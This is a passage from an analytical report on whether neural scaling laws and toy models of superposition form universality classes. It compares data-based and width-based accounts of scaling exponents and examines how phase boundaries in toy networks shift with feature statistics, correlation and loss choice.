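Neither *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* nor *Neural Scaling Universality* cites Batterman and Rice or was meant to meet their standard. The work on the inverse-width law still answers much of the question of which properties are necessary. The experiments removed some of the candidate properties, and the exponent changed both when the network left out most features and when α rose well above 1.5. The geometric argument shows why both conditions matter, since it requires that all the features have directions and that the loss does not come mostly from a few very rare or very common ones.

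Within the toy model, the argument shows why some details are irrelevant, as Batterman and Rice require. The bound (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) depends on the number of features, n, but this dependence fades as n grows. The activation density and the range of feature values affect only the coefficient. The argument therefore explains why different data lead to the same exponent, rather than just listing shared properties. It resembles Ronald Fisher's argument about sex ratios more than renormalization, since it finds a limit that applies to every arrangement of directions.

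The argument is weaker for the details that separate the toy model from a language model. One of these is the loss function, since language models use cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct token, and the toy model uses squared error. The 2025 paper treats each token's output direction as a feature and supposes that the final activation vector points exactly along the direction of the correct token. The loss then depends on the exponentials of the overlaps with all the other tokens. For a small overlap s,

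e^s ≈ 1 + s + s²/2

The sum of the squared terms is proportional to 1/m. The terms in s would cancel if positive and negative overlaps balanced, but tokens that can follow the same words, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", tend to have similar directions. The researchers assume that the resulting sum is a small constant that depends on the language but not on the width. If it depended on the width, the exponent could be different.

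Attention and the other parts of the layers get no such treatment. The toy model omits them, and the formula for the whole loss assumes that they affect the depth term and not the width term. Batterman and Rice would want an argument that they make no difference to the width term. Guo and colleagues likewise say that it remains to be verified whether their results extend to other architectures and losses. They also consider only a simple form of correlation, in which every feature is related to every other in the same way.

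Batterman and Rice's remaining question is why such different systems share the features that matter. For a language model, the question is why it would represent all its features instead of only the most frequent ones. The 2025 paper leaves this open, noting that language models reach strong superposition without anything that pulls their directions towards length 1. It suggests that softmax may be responsible, because the model can make an unlikely token less probable by giving it a direction that points away from the others. The trade-off Guo and colleagues found gives a more general answer, since any network wide enough for the number of features active at once does better by storing all its features. Applying this to a language model requires knowing how many features the model has and how many are active on a typical token.

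## The case that language-model scaling depends on the details of the data

Most theories of scaling contradict Liu and Gore's claim that the training text affects only the coefficients. In those theories, the exponents come from statistics of the data, so two identical networks trained on texts with different statistics could belong to different universality classes.

### Learning the common things first

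The usual argument starts from a list of things a model could learn, such as facts, skills or word pairs. A few come up constantly and most come up rarely. Suppose the k-th most common comes up with probability proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, and a model learns each thing once it has met it a few times. After D examples, it has learned roughly the first D^(1/α) things on the list. The errors on all the others add up to a loss that falls as

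1/D^(1 − 1/α)

Here a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss, with an exponent of 1/2 if α is 2 and 1/6 if α is 1.2. Marcus Hutter derived this relation in 2021 for a learner that memorises examples. Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach later found the same exponent for a simple model of word pairs, in which the loss falls with the number of training steps instead of the number of examples.

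The argument has a problem when applied to the most obvious list, words. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) gives α values of about 0.94 for two standard collections of English text. The predicted exponent shrinks to zero as α falls to 1, and the formula no longer applies below 1. Perhaps skills have a steeper distribution than words, but then someone has to identify the skills and count them.

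### Two measurements of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the scaling exponent from two measurable properties of text, both concerning the order of tokens, without using a list of skills. Their theory covers models large enough, and trained long enough, that only the amount of data limits them.

One property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the second appears exactly n places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. The differences fill a large table, whose largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. It falls roughly as 1/n^β. (This β is unrelated to the critical exponent of fluids.)

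The other property is how much a longer context helps prediction. The entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach using those n tokens. This entropy falls towards a limit as n grows, and its distance from the limit shrinks as 1/n^γ.

A small training set hides weak correlations. Counts based on D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a correlation at distance n only if 1/n^β is larger than that. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as

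n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of the tokens within this distance and no use of those beyond it, its avoidable loss is the entropy gap at n*. This falls as

1/D^(γ/(2β))

In one of the two collections of text, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Ten times as much data then lets the model use 3.7 times as much preceding text, which cuts the avoidable loss by about 35%. Halving that loss takes about 42 times as much data.

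The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within reach. If it learns this slowly, the slow learning sets the exponent instead, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks. They tested the assumption on a transformer with contexts of up to 12 tokens. Given ample data, the loss at each context length approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

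### Predicted and measured exponents

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. For each dataset they trained many GPT-2-style models, with roughly 98 million to 600 million parameters, on different amounts of text. For TinyStories they also trained LLaMA-style models. The measured exponents below come from the first eight points on each learning curve.

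| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

This agreement is impressive for a theory with no parameters fitted to the learning curves. For TinyStories, the agreement weakens as the fit includes larger training sets. With twelve points, the interval is 0.149 to 0.175, which barely reaches the predicted range. Some weakening is expected, because the formula should fail once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model accepts.

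The theory also predicts that the losses at different context lengths will lie on one curve after rescaling by β and γ. This resembles Batterman's magnetization curves, which keep their shape when the axes are rescaled. The rescaling worked well for the GPT-2-style models. For the LLaMA-style model it worked best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss fits an exponent of 0.185, a discrepancy that Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain.

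The claim of "no free parameters" also needs some qualification, because measuring β and γ involves choices. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. The WikiText value of γ comes from three points. It also doesn't come from the text alone, because long contexts almost never repeat, so nobody can estimate the entropy by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues use the losses of trained models instead. That would be close to circular if every kind of network gave its own γ, but they got consistent curves from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models, from Mamba, which does not use attention, and from infini-gram, which looks up sequences of tokens.

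The contrast between the two rows matters more for universality than the match within each. The same kind of network had a different exponent when it learned from different text, and the exponent changed in the direction the theory predicts, so β and γ are relevant details in Batterman's sense.

Cagnetta and colleagues still suggest that a broad range of deep architectures forms a universality class, whose members share an exponent determined by the data and differ in their coefficients. So they agree with Liu and Gore that an explanation of scaling can omit many details of the architecture, but disagree about whether it can omit the details of the data.

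Two collections of text are a small sample, but there is some broader evidence. Han, Ziyin and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Scaling Laws* that scaling laws stay the same under transformations of the data that preserve all information, and change predictably under those that destroy some. For example, consistently replacing each token with its own new symbol would preserve the information, while adding noise would destroy some of it. They tested this on language, images and speech, and recovered data exponents to within 3%. If they are right, some details of the data are relevant to scaling and others are not, and the debate should be about which details matter.

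### Power laws from data that have none

Loss can follow a power law even when the data does not, contrary to what the simple argument about common and rare skills suggests. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) generated sequences from a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links by walking from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. No power law describes how often points occur or how likely each step is. Yet when two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, their loss fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75 for the amount of data and 1.03 for the number of parameters.

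So a power law in the loss does not require one in the data. Liu and Gore cite this result in support of their view, and it does support them on that point. But it does not show that the exponents are independent of the data, and other experiments in the same paper suggest that they depend on it.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on four kinds of text of increasing complexity. The simplest came from a bigram model, which generates each token based only on the one before. The next two came from small transformers trained on real text, and the last was real text.

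| Training text | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

They describe the exponent for parameters as falling steadily with complexity, but nearly all of the fall comes with the first increase in complexity. The last three values differ by less than their spread across training runs of different sizes.

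These results are awkward for both sides. The exponent for data changes much less than the one for parameters, even though the bigram text has none of the longer-range structure that Cagnetta and colleagues rely on. But the exponent for parameters roughly halves when only the text changes. The networks had the same depth and vocabulary in all four cases, so their parameter count depended on width in the same way. Their loss must therefore have fallen differently with width too, which we would not expect from a law that is independent of the data.

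Liu and Gore could answer that their laws describe large, well-trained models, and that these networks were neither. Barkeshli and colleagues think that small models often fall short because they fail to learn a solution they could represent. They also found that the exponents were sensitive to the range of sizes in the fit. But this defence would make it harder to count the random walks as evidence for Liu and Gore's class.

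### Early and late in training

Liu and Gore reply to Cagnetta and colleagues with what they call "one possible reconciliation". They write that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with early language-model training, and that the exponent later rises to about 1/3. In their account, a model early in training spreads its probability over many tokens, so softmax is only weakly nonlinear and the exponent depends on the data. Once the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, the mechanism behind the one-third law sets the exponent.

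The evidence is better for the later stage than for the earlier one. Liu and colleagues fitted the one-third law to the later training of the Pythia family of language models, and wrote that the early stage "probably" has flatter outputs and follows different dynamics. They did not test whether β and γ predict the early stage's exponent.

The reply also doesn't quite fit the experiments it is meant to explain. Each of Cagnetta and colleagues' points is a separate model trained on repeated passes through a fixed set of text, not a snapshot from early in training. The GPT-2-style models typically made 8 to 20 passes, with settings tuned for the lowest loss on new text. A model that has learned all it can from a small amount of text is in a different position from one that has just started training on a large amount. The reconciliation would need evidence that the outputs of these finished models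 were still flat.

The order of the two stages is a further difficulty. A model that has read D tokens once should not do better than the best possible model of its kind trained on the same tokens. Suppose the best achievable loss has an exponent of 0.15. A thousand times more data would then reduce the avoidable part of that loss to 35% of its earlier value, whereas an exponent of 1/3 would reduce it to 10%. The steeper law would eventually fall below the best achievable loss, so it cannot continue indefinitely unless the shallower law also steepens. The shallower law might steepen if correlations fade more slowly at long distances. With WikiText's γ, the formula gives 1/3 if β drops to about 0.4, in which case the late exponent would also come from the data.

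The two groups may disagree partly because they fit their curves differently. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that ignoring the irreducible loss, which no model can avoid, can make an exponent look less than half its true size. If half of the current loss is irreducible, a true exponent of 1/3 looks like 1/6, or about 0.17. Liu and colleagues subtract a constant before measuring the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to fit the loss without subtracting a constant, and to estimate γ the same way. If so, their prediction and their measurement could both be too low and still agree.

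Cagnetta and colleagues do not answer the reply. They mention the 2025 superposition paper and Barkeshli's experiments only as cases where power laws arise without power laws in the data, and say that their own work concerns natural language. They admit that their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and they leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

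### More text or a wider network

The dispute so far is mostly about how loss falls as a model trains on more text, whereas the inverse-width law describes how loss falls as a model gets more dimensions. Liu and Gore's formula has a separate term for each. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the exponent of 1/3 for training on new text is doubtful, but the part of the loss due to limited representation could still fall as 1/m.

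A theory can derive the exponents for data and width from the same statistic and still give them different values. In the argument about common and rare things, an α of 1.2 gives an exponent of 1/6 for data. If the network instead has unlimited data but room for only m things, as in weak superposition, the exponent for width is 1/5.

Enoch and Dohmatob extend the data-based view to width. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone. It gives each token a fixed random direction in a space of limited width and learns only how to read the next token from that direction. The error caused by limited width depends on the vocabulary size and on how unequal the token frequencies are. When their equations are solved numerically for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and an α of 0.94, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 removes only about 13% of this error, compared with half under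 the inverse-width law.

Enoch and Dohmatob found that their predictions closely matched experiments on real text, but those experiments used the same simple model, not a transformer. The model is also linear and minimises squared error, and Liu and Gore expect exponents to depend on the data in such models. Its directions overlap, so overlap alone is not enough to produce the inverse-width law. A defender of that law has to explain why language models resemble the toy superposition model, with its ReLU and trained directions, more than this one.

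### Putting the data into the explanation

If β and γ set an exponent, an explanation of that exponent has to include them. Batterman and Rice would require this because changing β or γ takes a model out of the class with that exponent, and Povich would require it because the behaviour depends on them. The derivation from Cagnetta and colleagues partly satisfies both accounts. It shows how the exponent would change if the text were different, and it gives a reason why the exponent doesn't depend on the architecture, at least for networks that learn quickly within their usable context.

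Scaling could depend on the data and still be universal, just as critical exponents are universal even though they depend on dimension. But real materials have only a few possible dimensions, so very different systems often share one. β and γ can vary continuously, and they seem to differ between TinyStories and WikiText. If every body of text has its own pair of values, each could define its own class, and we would learn little about language models in general from a shared class.

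The toy superposition model cannot provide this part of the explanation. Its inputs are unordered lists of features, with no distance between tokens and no context length, so β and γ are not defined for it. The case for it as a minimal model therefore has to rest on scaling with width.

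## Whether a phase diagram is the kind of thing a universality class shares

Systems in the same universality class can have different phase diagrams. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent β but different critical temperatures, and β describes their behaviour only close to the critical point. Well below that point, water's density jumps when it boils, and no critical exponent describes the jump. We also cannot work out one fluid's boiling point from another's.

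At most of the boundaries that Elhage and colleagues drew for two or three features, two loss curves cross and the best solution jumps from one arrangement of features to another, which resembles boiling more than a critical point.

So even if toy models and language models shared a universality class in the physicists' sense, their phase boundaries could lie in different places. Changing a detail of the toy model and checking whether and how the boundary changes can help show what else they might share.

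### Moving the boundary

In the calculation for two features in one dimension, active features took random values between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues describe this choice as arbitrary and add that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. Fixing the values at 1 moves the boundary for equally important features from p ≈ 0.57 to 1/3. If feature 2 has a lower importance, r, the loss is r p(1 − p) when the network leaves it out and p²(1 + r) when the network stores both. Storing both is therefore better when

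p < r/(1 + 2r)

We can repeat this for exponentially distributed values, where most active features are weak and a few are strong. The table compares the three cases, using the same candidate solutions as before.

| Values of active features | Storing both is better when | Threshold at r = 1 | Threshold at r = 0.1 | Threshold for very small r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random between 0 and 1 | p < 4r/(2 + 5r) | 0.57 | 0.16 | about 2r |
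| Always 1 | p < r/(1 + 2r) | 0.33 | 0.083 | about r |
| Exponential | p < 4r/(1 + 3r) | 1 | 0.31 | about 4r |

Exponential values move the boundary a long way. When the two features are equally important, it reaches p = 1, so storing both beats leaving one out at any sparsity. At p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a network should store both features if their values are exponential and only one otherwise.

But in the last column, the threshold for small r is proportional to r in all three cases, and only the coefficient changes. This coefficient is the mean square of an active feature's value, divided by the mean square of the smaller of two such values. Spreading the values out raises the coefficient, because when two features are both active, the weaker one is then usually much weaker and causes little error.

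The pattern holds only if the mean square is finite. For some power-law distributions, extreme values make the mean square infinite, although the mean square of the smaller of two values is finite. Leaving out a feature would then produce infinitely more loss than storing it, and there would be no boundary. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar sensitivity in a related network. There is a critical sparsity if active features have values of +1 or −1, but the condition for one never holds if their values follow a bell curve.

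### Universality or counting?

The exponent of the linear boundary comes from counting how many features have to be active before the network makes an error, which is one if it leaves a feature out and two if it stores a pair in opposite directions. The exponent is therefore 1 for many distributions of values, which can make the boundary look universal. Apart from constants, the loss from leaving a feature out is r p and the loss from overlap is p², and setting them equal gives a threshold proportional to r. If overlap did harm only when three features were active at once, its loss would be proportional to p³ and the threshold would be proportional to √r.

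Some universality in physics also comes from counting. Landau's theory writes the energy of a magnet near its critical temperature T_c as

aM² + bM⁴

where M is the magnetization, b is a positive constant and a is proportional to T − T_c. Below T_c, the energy is lowest when M² = −a/2b, so M grows as the square root of T_c − T. The exponent of 1/2 comes from the powers 2 and 4, whatever the magnet is made of. This exponent is correct above four dimensions, so an exponent can be universal even if its derivation is almost trivial.

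In three dimensions, however, fluctuations change the exponent to about 0.326, a value that comparing powers cannot give. If a fluid and a magnet both have this exponent, that is good evidence that they share a class. An exponent of 1 is weaker evidence, because systems with nothing else in common can share it. So although the linear boundary is universal among toy networks that meet the conditions of the counting argument, finding one in another kind of network would be weak evidence that it belongs to the same class.

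### A continuous transition in large networks

Guo and colleagues looked for a continuous transition in a network with very many features, which would match critical phenomena more closely. They kept the architecture and squared error of the original toy model but made all the features equally important, so their diagrams have no axis for importance. They varied the width m, the average number of active features E, and how much the features differ in frequency.

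Most of the experiments used 10,000 features, with active values between 0 and 2. To count the features that a trained network represents, they used the lengths s_i of the feature directions:

R = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

If 3,000 features have directions of the same length and the rest have length zero, R is 3,000. The order parameter is R/n, the fraction of features the network represents.

When all features were equally frequent and 50 were active on average, narrow networks split them into two groups, one with directions whose lengths were of order 1 and one with directions that had almost vanished. Nothing in the data distinguished the groups, so which features were dropped must have depended on chance in the starting weights or the training examples. Similarly, when a magnet cools without an outside field, its magnetization settles on one of two equally good directions.

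As the width increased, the network represented more features, until every feature had a direction of nearly the same length. R/n approached 1 without a jump. The transition separates networks that leave some features out from networks that represent them all. Superposition occurs on both sides of it, since the network represented more features than it had dimensions in both cases. Guo and colleagues show that for sparse, independent and equally frequent features, a network without superposition is never the best solution.

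Guo and colleagues then mapped R/n for different widths and numbers of active features. The critical width rose with E, and when they divided each critical width by E ln(n/E), the results for different E were close. This supports the predicted dependence on E. But the networks all had the same design and the same n, and the test concerns where the transition happens, whereas physicists who rescale magnetization curves compare the shapes of whole curves near the transition.

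Far below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from missing features and is roughly proportional to E. Far above it, the loss comes from interference and follows the inverse-width law.

The approximate theory also shows why the change is gradual. Let f be the fraction of features that the network represents. Each of these features receives interference from the others, so the total interference is proportional to f². The features left out add a loss proportional to 1 − f. For a given E and n, the loss is then

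L = A f²/m + B(1 − f)

where A and B do not depend on the width. The best fraction is f = Bm/2A, which grows steadily with the width until it reaches 1 at the critical width m* = 2A/B. In this approximation, the loss is 3B/4 at half the critical width, B/2 at the critical width and B/4 at twice the critical width. The slope of the loss is the same just below and just above m*, and only its curvature jumps. In the two-feature diagram, by contrast, the slope itself jumps.

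### No measured critical exponent

This formula implies a critical exponent. Below the transition, the fraction of missing features is

1 − f = (m* − m)/m*

so it vanishes in proportion to the distance from the critical width, with an exponent of 1. The exponent again comes from counting, this time from the balance between a term in f² and a term in f.

Nobody has checked it. Guo and colleagues say they did not locate the critical point precisely and used their diagrams only for the trend in the critical width. The simple formula also may not describe their networks near the transition. It implies that represented features per dimension, R/m, is constant below the critical width, but in the trained networks R/m peaked around the transition. The formula assumes that ln(n/E) is very large, but ln(n/E) was only about 5.3 in these networks.

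Another sign of a critical point is that fluctuations grow as a system approaches it. Guo and colleagues trained networks from ten random starting points at several widths. The spread in R/n increased only mildly below the transition, and the relative spread in the loss had no peak there. They suggest the effect is too weak to see at their resolution.

Large fluctuations may be unlikely here, because each feature in a wide network overlaps slightly with thousands of others and the separate contributions tend to average out. For the same reason, Landau's exponents are correct for physical systems in which every particle interacts equally with every other. If this carries over to toy networks, their critical exponents will be simple numbers that many unrelated systems share.

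The position of the transition is certainly not universal. With the mean value of active features held constant, the critical width fell as the values became more spread out, which agrees with the two-feature calculation. The simplest formula for the critical width predicts the opposite, and Guo and colleagues got the right trend only by solving their fuller approximation numerically. The critical width rose when the number of active features varied more from input to input.

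Uneven feature frequencies can remove the transition. When frequencies fell as 1/i^α, represented and missing features remained distinct groups up to an α of about 1. When α was 2, the lengths of the directions varied continuously from common features to rare ones, with no clear division between the groups. If features of language are distributed like English tokens, with an α just below 1, language models lie near the edge of the range where the transition exists.

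### Weights that matter only on average

The boundaries depend on the data, but much of what happens inside a large toy network depends on very little. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied a version of the model with many interchangeable features and separate matrices for compressing and reading them. The output for feature i is

ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b)

where x_i is the feature's true value and ν_i is the interference from all the others. Since ν_i is the sum of many small contributions, it follows a bell curve, and only its typical size σ matters. The loss therefore depends on three numbers, a, b and σ, although the network has millions of weights. In trained networks with up to 8,192 features, these numbers became more nearly equal across features as the networks grew.

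The three researchers tested this by building a network whose weights had an obvious pattern. They started with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and used a random selection of its rows to make σ as small as possible. When plotted, these weights look like a Persian rug, while those of a trained network look like noise. After the researchers adjusted a and b, the two networks had essentially the same loss.

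Guo and colleagues found something similar when they gave features random directions and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss of these networks bent in much the same way as that of fully trained ones.

These results come close to what Batterman and Rice ask for. The experiments show that the individual weights do not matter, and the argument about sums of many small contributions explains why. But the irrelevant details here are the weights of a toy network, and the argument does not apply to the differences between a toy network and a language model.

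Cowsik and colleagues also derived how the loss scales when features are sparse. In very narrow networks, the loss per feature is about p/3. When the ratio of width to number of features, m/n, is much larger than p, the loss per feature is about p²n/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying both by n gives a total loss proportional to E in narrow networks and to E²/m in wide ones, as in the later theory.

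They proved that no other activation function applied to each output separately can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The phase diagrams of small networks had differed considerably between activation functions, but a constant factor is enough to move a boundary. The result only limits how much better another function could be, and some are far worse. Without any nonlinearity, for instance, the loss falls only linearly as the width grows. A nonlinearity that filters out interference is therefore a relevant detail, even if its exact shape is not.

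The two groups describe narrow networks differently. Cowsik and colleagues treat all features alike at every width, so they do not consider solutions that represent some features and drop others. Their three numbers best describe networks on the wide side of the transition.

### Boundaries that coincide

Phase boundaries can be universal, though physicists do not expect them to be, and a problem closely related to superposition provides an example. Suppose a signal is a list of n numbers, of which only k are non-zero, and we know only m weighted sums of those numbers, where m is less than n. Many lists fit these sums. A standard method chooses the list whose absolute values have the smallest total, and this is often the original signal.

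For sums with random weights drawn from a bell curve, mathematicians had proved that a diagram of k/m against m/n has a sharp boundary. If the lists are long, the method almost always succeeds below the boundary and almost always fails above it. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, asked whether the boundary depends on the bell-curve weights. They tried eight other types, including random 0s and 1s, tables that were mostly zeros, and rows of a Hadamard matrix. The study took 2,948,000 optimizations and almost seven years of processor time.

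The boundaries were too close to tell apart on a graph. Statistical tests ruled out exact agreement at finite sizes, but the differences shrank roughly as one over the square root of n, and the results were consistent with a single curve in the limit of very long lists.

Donoho and Tanner suggest calling this "rigidity" and point out that it is much stronger than universality in statistical physics, where the position of a transition can vary. Different fluids, for example, have different critical temperatures.

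The curve stays the same only under certain changes. If the method can assume that the non-zero numbers are all positive, it succeeds in more cases and the curve is higher. Other recovery methods have boundaries in other places, and a table made entirely of 1s produces no useful transition. The sizes of the non-zero numbers don't move the curve, whereas the values of active features do move the boundary in the toy model. The toy model also has to read every feature in one step and always leaves some error, while the optimization can recover the signal exactly.

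In 2009, Donoho and Tanner posed the open problem of which types of random weights belonged to the class. Oymak and Tropp (2015) solved a large part of it in *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications*. They proved that the boundary is in the same place for all tables whose entries are independent, symmetric about zero and have the same variance, provided that extreme values are not too common. Nearly all the entries can be zero. The theorem does not cover the Hadamard tables, whose entries depend on one another.

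Their theorem describes when a random table of weights turns some list in a given set entirely into zeros. This matters for recovery because two signals give the same sums exactly when their difference gives only zeros. The position of the boundary depends on the set's statistical dimension, a measure of its size. For example, the set of all lists of 64 non-negative numbers, not all zero, has a statistical dimension of 32. With many fewer than 32 sums, some list in the set almost certainly gives only zeros, and with many more, almost certainly none does. The statistical dimension does not depend on the weights, so changing them does not move the boundary.

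### Which kind of universality would explain

Both kinds of universality could satisfy Batterman and Rice's account, which requires stable behaviour and a reason for its stability, but does not require the behaviour to be an exponent. The 2009 experiments resemble Michael Fisher's imaginary computer, since they established that the boundary was stable without explaining why. The later proof explains the stability by replacing most of the entries of one random table with entries drawn from a bell curve and showing that the result hardly changes. This is very close to Batterman's idea of gradually turning one system into another, and it does not use the renormalization group.

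Oymak and Tropp also show that tables can belong to the same class for one behaviour but not another, so one has to say which behaviour is meant. The smallest amount by which a table can stretch the lists in a given set is nearly the same for all the tables they consider, but the largest amount is not.

Toy models and language models are unlikely to share a phase boundary. Even within the toy model, the boundary moves when the values of active features, their frequencies or their tendency to occur together change. There is no reason to think a language model would match the toy model's settings for all three.

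The method of reading features back is another difficulty, because it can change how the required width scales as well as the coefficient. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features if it has to work for every combination of them. Sparse optimization needs a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. In a language model, the later layers read the features, and researchers would have to find out which of these methods those layers resemble.

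A shared exponent is more plausible. For example, language models might begin to represent all their features at a width of about c E ln(n/E), where c differs from the toy model's coefficient, and follow the inverse-width law at larger widths. Batterman and Rice would then want an argument that attention, depth and the statistics of text affect only c.

Such a class would leave out where the boundary lies in a particular model, which is what some researchers most want to know. Anyone who hopes to train a language model without superposition needs that location, and they cannot derive it from a toy model's exponent.

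## Which details of the toy model change its results

By changing one detail of the toy model at a time, researchers have begun to find out which of its differences from language models matter. They have varied feature frequencies, activation density, weight decay, and the values of active features. They have also tried features that occur together, a task that requires computation, a different loss, and different starting weights.

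### Features that occur together

In the two-feature calculation, rare features can share a dimension because both are active with probability p², which shrinks faster than p. This assumes the features are independent, but many properties of text are not. For example, a passage that mentions a goalkeeper probably also mentions football. If c is the chance that one feature is active when the other is, then both are active with probability cp.

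The following calculation, which is this report's own, repeats the earlier comparison between leaving out feature 2 and storing both features in opposite directions. Leaving out feature 2 still gives a loss of r(p/3 − p²/4), but storing both now gives a loss of cp(1 + r)/6.

When p is small we can ignore p², and p then cancels from the comparison. Storing both gives the lower loss when

r > c/(2 − c)

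The threshold rises with c, from about 0.05 at c = 0.1 to 1/3 at c = 0.5 and 0.82 at c = 0.9. So when c is 0.5, a feature a quarter as important as its partner is never worth storing opposite it, however rare the two become. If features are independent, even a very unimportant one is worth storing once it is rare enough.

Using other weights would not make the comparison depend on sparsity. When c is fixed and p is small, nearly all the unavoidable error comes from inputs with one or both features active, and the probability of each kind of input is proportional to p. Halving p therefore halves the loss of every arrangement and leaves their order unchanged.

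Weaker links between features can change the boundary's exponent without removing the boundary. Suppose both features are active together with probability p^1.5, which is more often than if they were independent but still a vanishing share of the time as p approaches zero. For small r, the threshold is then p < 4r² instead of roughly p < 2r. Independence is therefore a relevant detail for this boundary, because changing it alters the exponent of r as well as the coefficient.

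The calculation leaves out the "confused" solution, in which both features point the same way. For two equally important features, this solution has a loss of p/3 − cp/4, compared with cp/3 when they point in opposite directions. The confused solution therefore has the lower loss when c exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

Elhage and colleagues saw both kinds of arrangement in trained networks. They trained a network with two dimensions on three pairs of features, where the members of a pair were always active together but had unrelated values. When the features were sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged into one direction representing its sum. In general, their networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was not, and merged them as a last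 resort. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

So superposition persisted even when the features within each pair were correlated. A feature could still overlap with features from other pairs, which occurred independently of it, whereas in the two-feature calculation there is only one other feature to overlap with. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, features in the same set had nearly perpendicular directions and overlapped mostly with features in the other set.

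In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on two sets of 100 features, with each input activating two features from the same set. Overlaps between features from different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative, as one would expect if features that are never active together share dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features helped to reconstruct one another and formed clusters and rings that resemble structures in language models.

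Correlation may matter less for the inverse-width law. Suppose features come in bundles of g that are always active together. In the worst case, all the members of a bundle interfere with a given readout in the same direction, and the variance of the interference is about gE/m instead of E/m, where E is the average number of active features. Correlation would then raise the coefficient but leave the exponent at 1, provided that g does not grow with the width and the network can tell the members of a bundle apart. This is a rough estimate, and the experiments of Elhage and colleagues and of Olah and colleagues did not measure how loss depends on width.

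### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The original toy model only stores its features and reads them back, while a language model also computes with them. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote three papers on whether a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among features. Their conclusions changed as details of the set-up were removed.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, whose values ranged from −1 to 1. A naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. Each ignored feature adds 1/6 to the squared error when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were computing all 100 functions. But Braun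 and colleagues already suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than a solution using superposition should.

The improvement turned out to come from a part of the design that was not meant to matter. The network represented its features as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection added the layer's input to its output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection passed on each feature together with a little of the other 99. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons were in effect learning

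ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of these small mixing weights. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the mixing and continued its training without it, the loss went straight back to the naive level. The advantage also grew with the size of the mixing weights, up to about 0.03.

This is good evidence that the mixing produced the advantage, though it does not fully explain how. Bhagat and colleagues hand-built a solution from M alone, which followed the same trend but did not match the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs. The naive figure of 0.083 applies only without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the best naive solution with mixing.

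In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and then changed the loss. With squared error, the network again computed only half of the 100 features. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all of them about equally well.

A higher power in the loss increases the penalty for concentrating the error on a few features. Under squared error, one error of 0.8 adds as much loss as 16 errors of 0.2. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 256 of them, so spreading small errors over many features becomes the better choice.

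To measure how evenly the error was spread across features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided its standard deviation by its mean. A network that is perfect on half its features and equally bad on the rest scores 1. With squared error, the score was 0.999. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and hardly varied over ten random starts.

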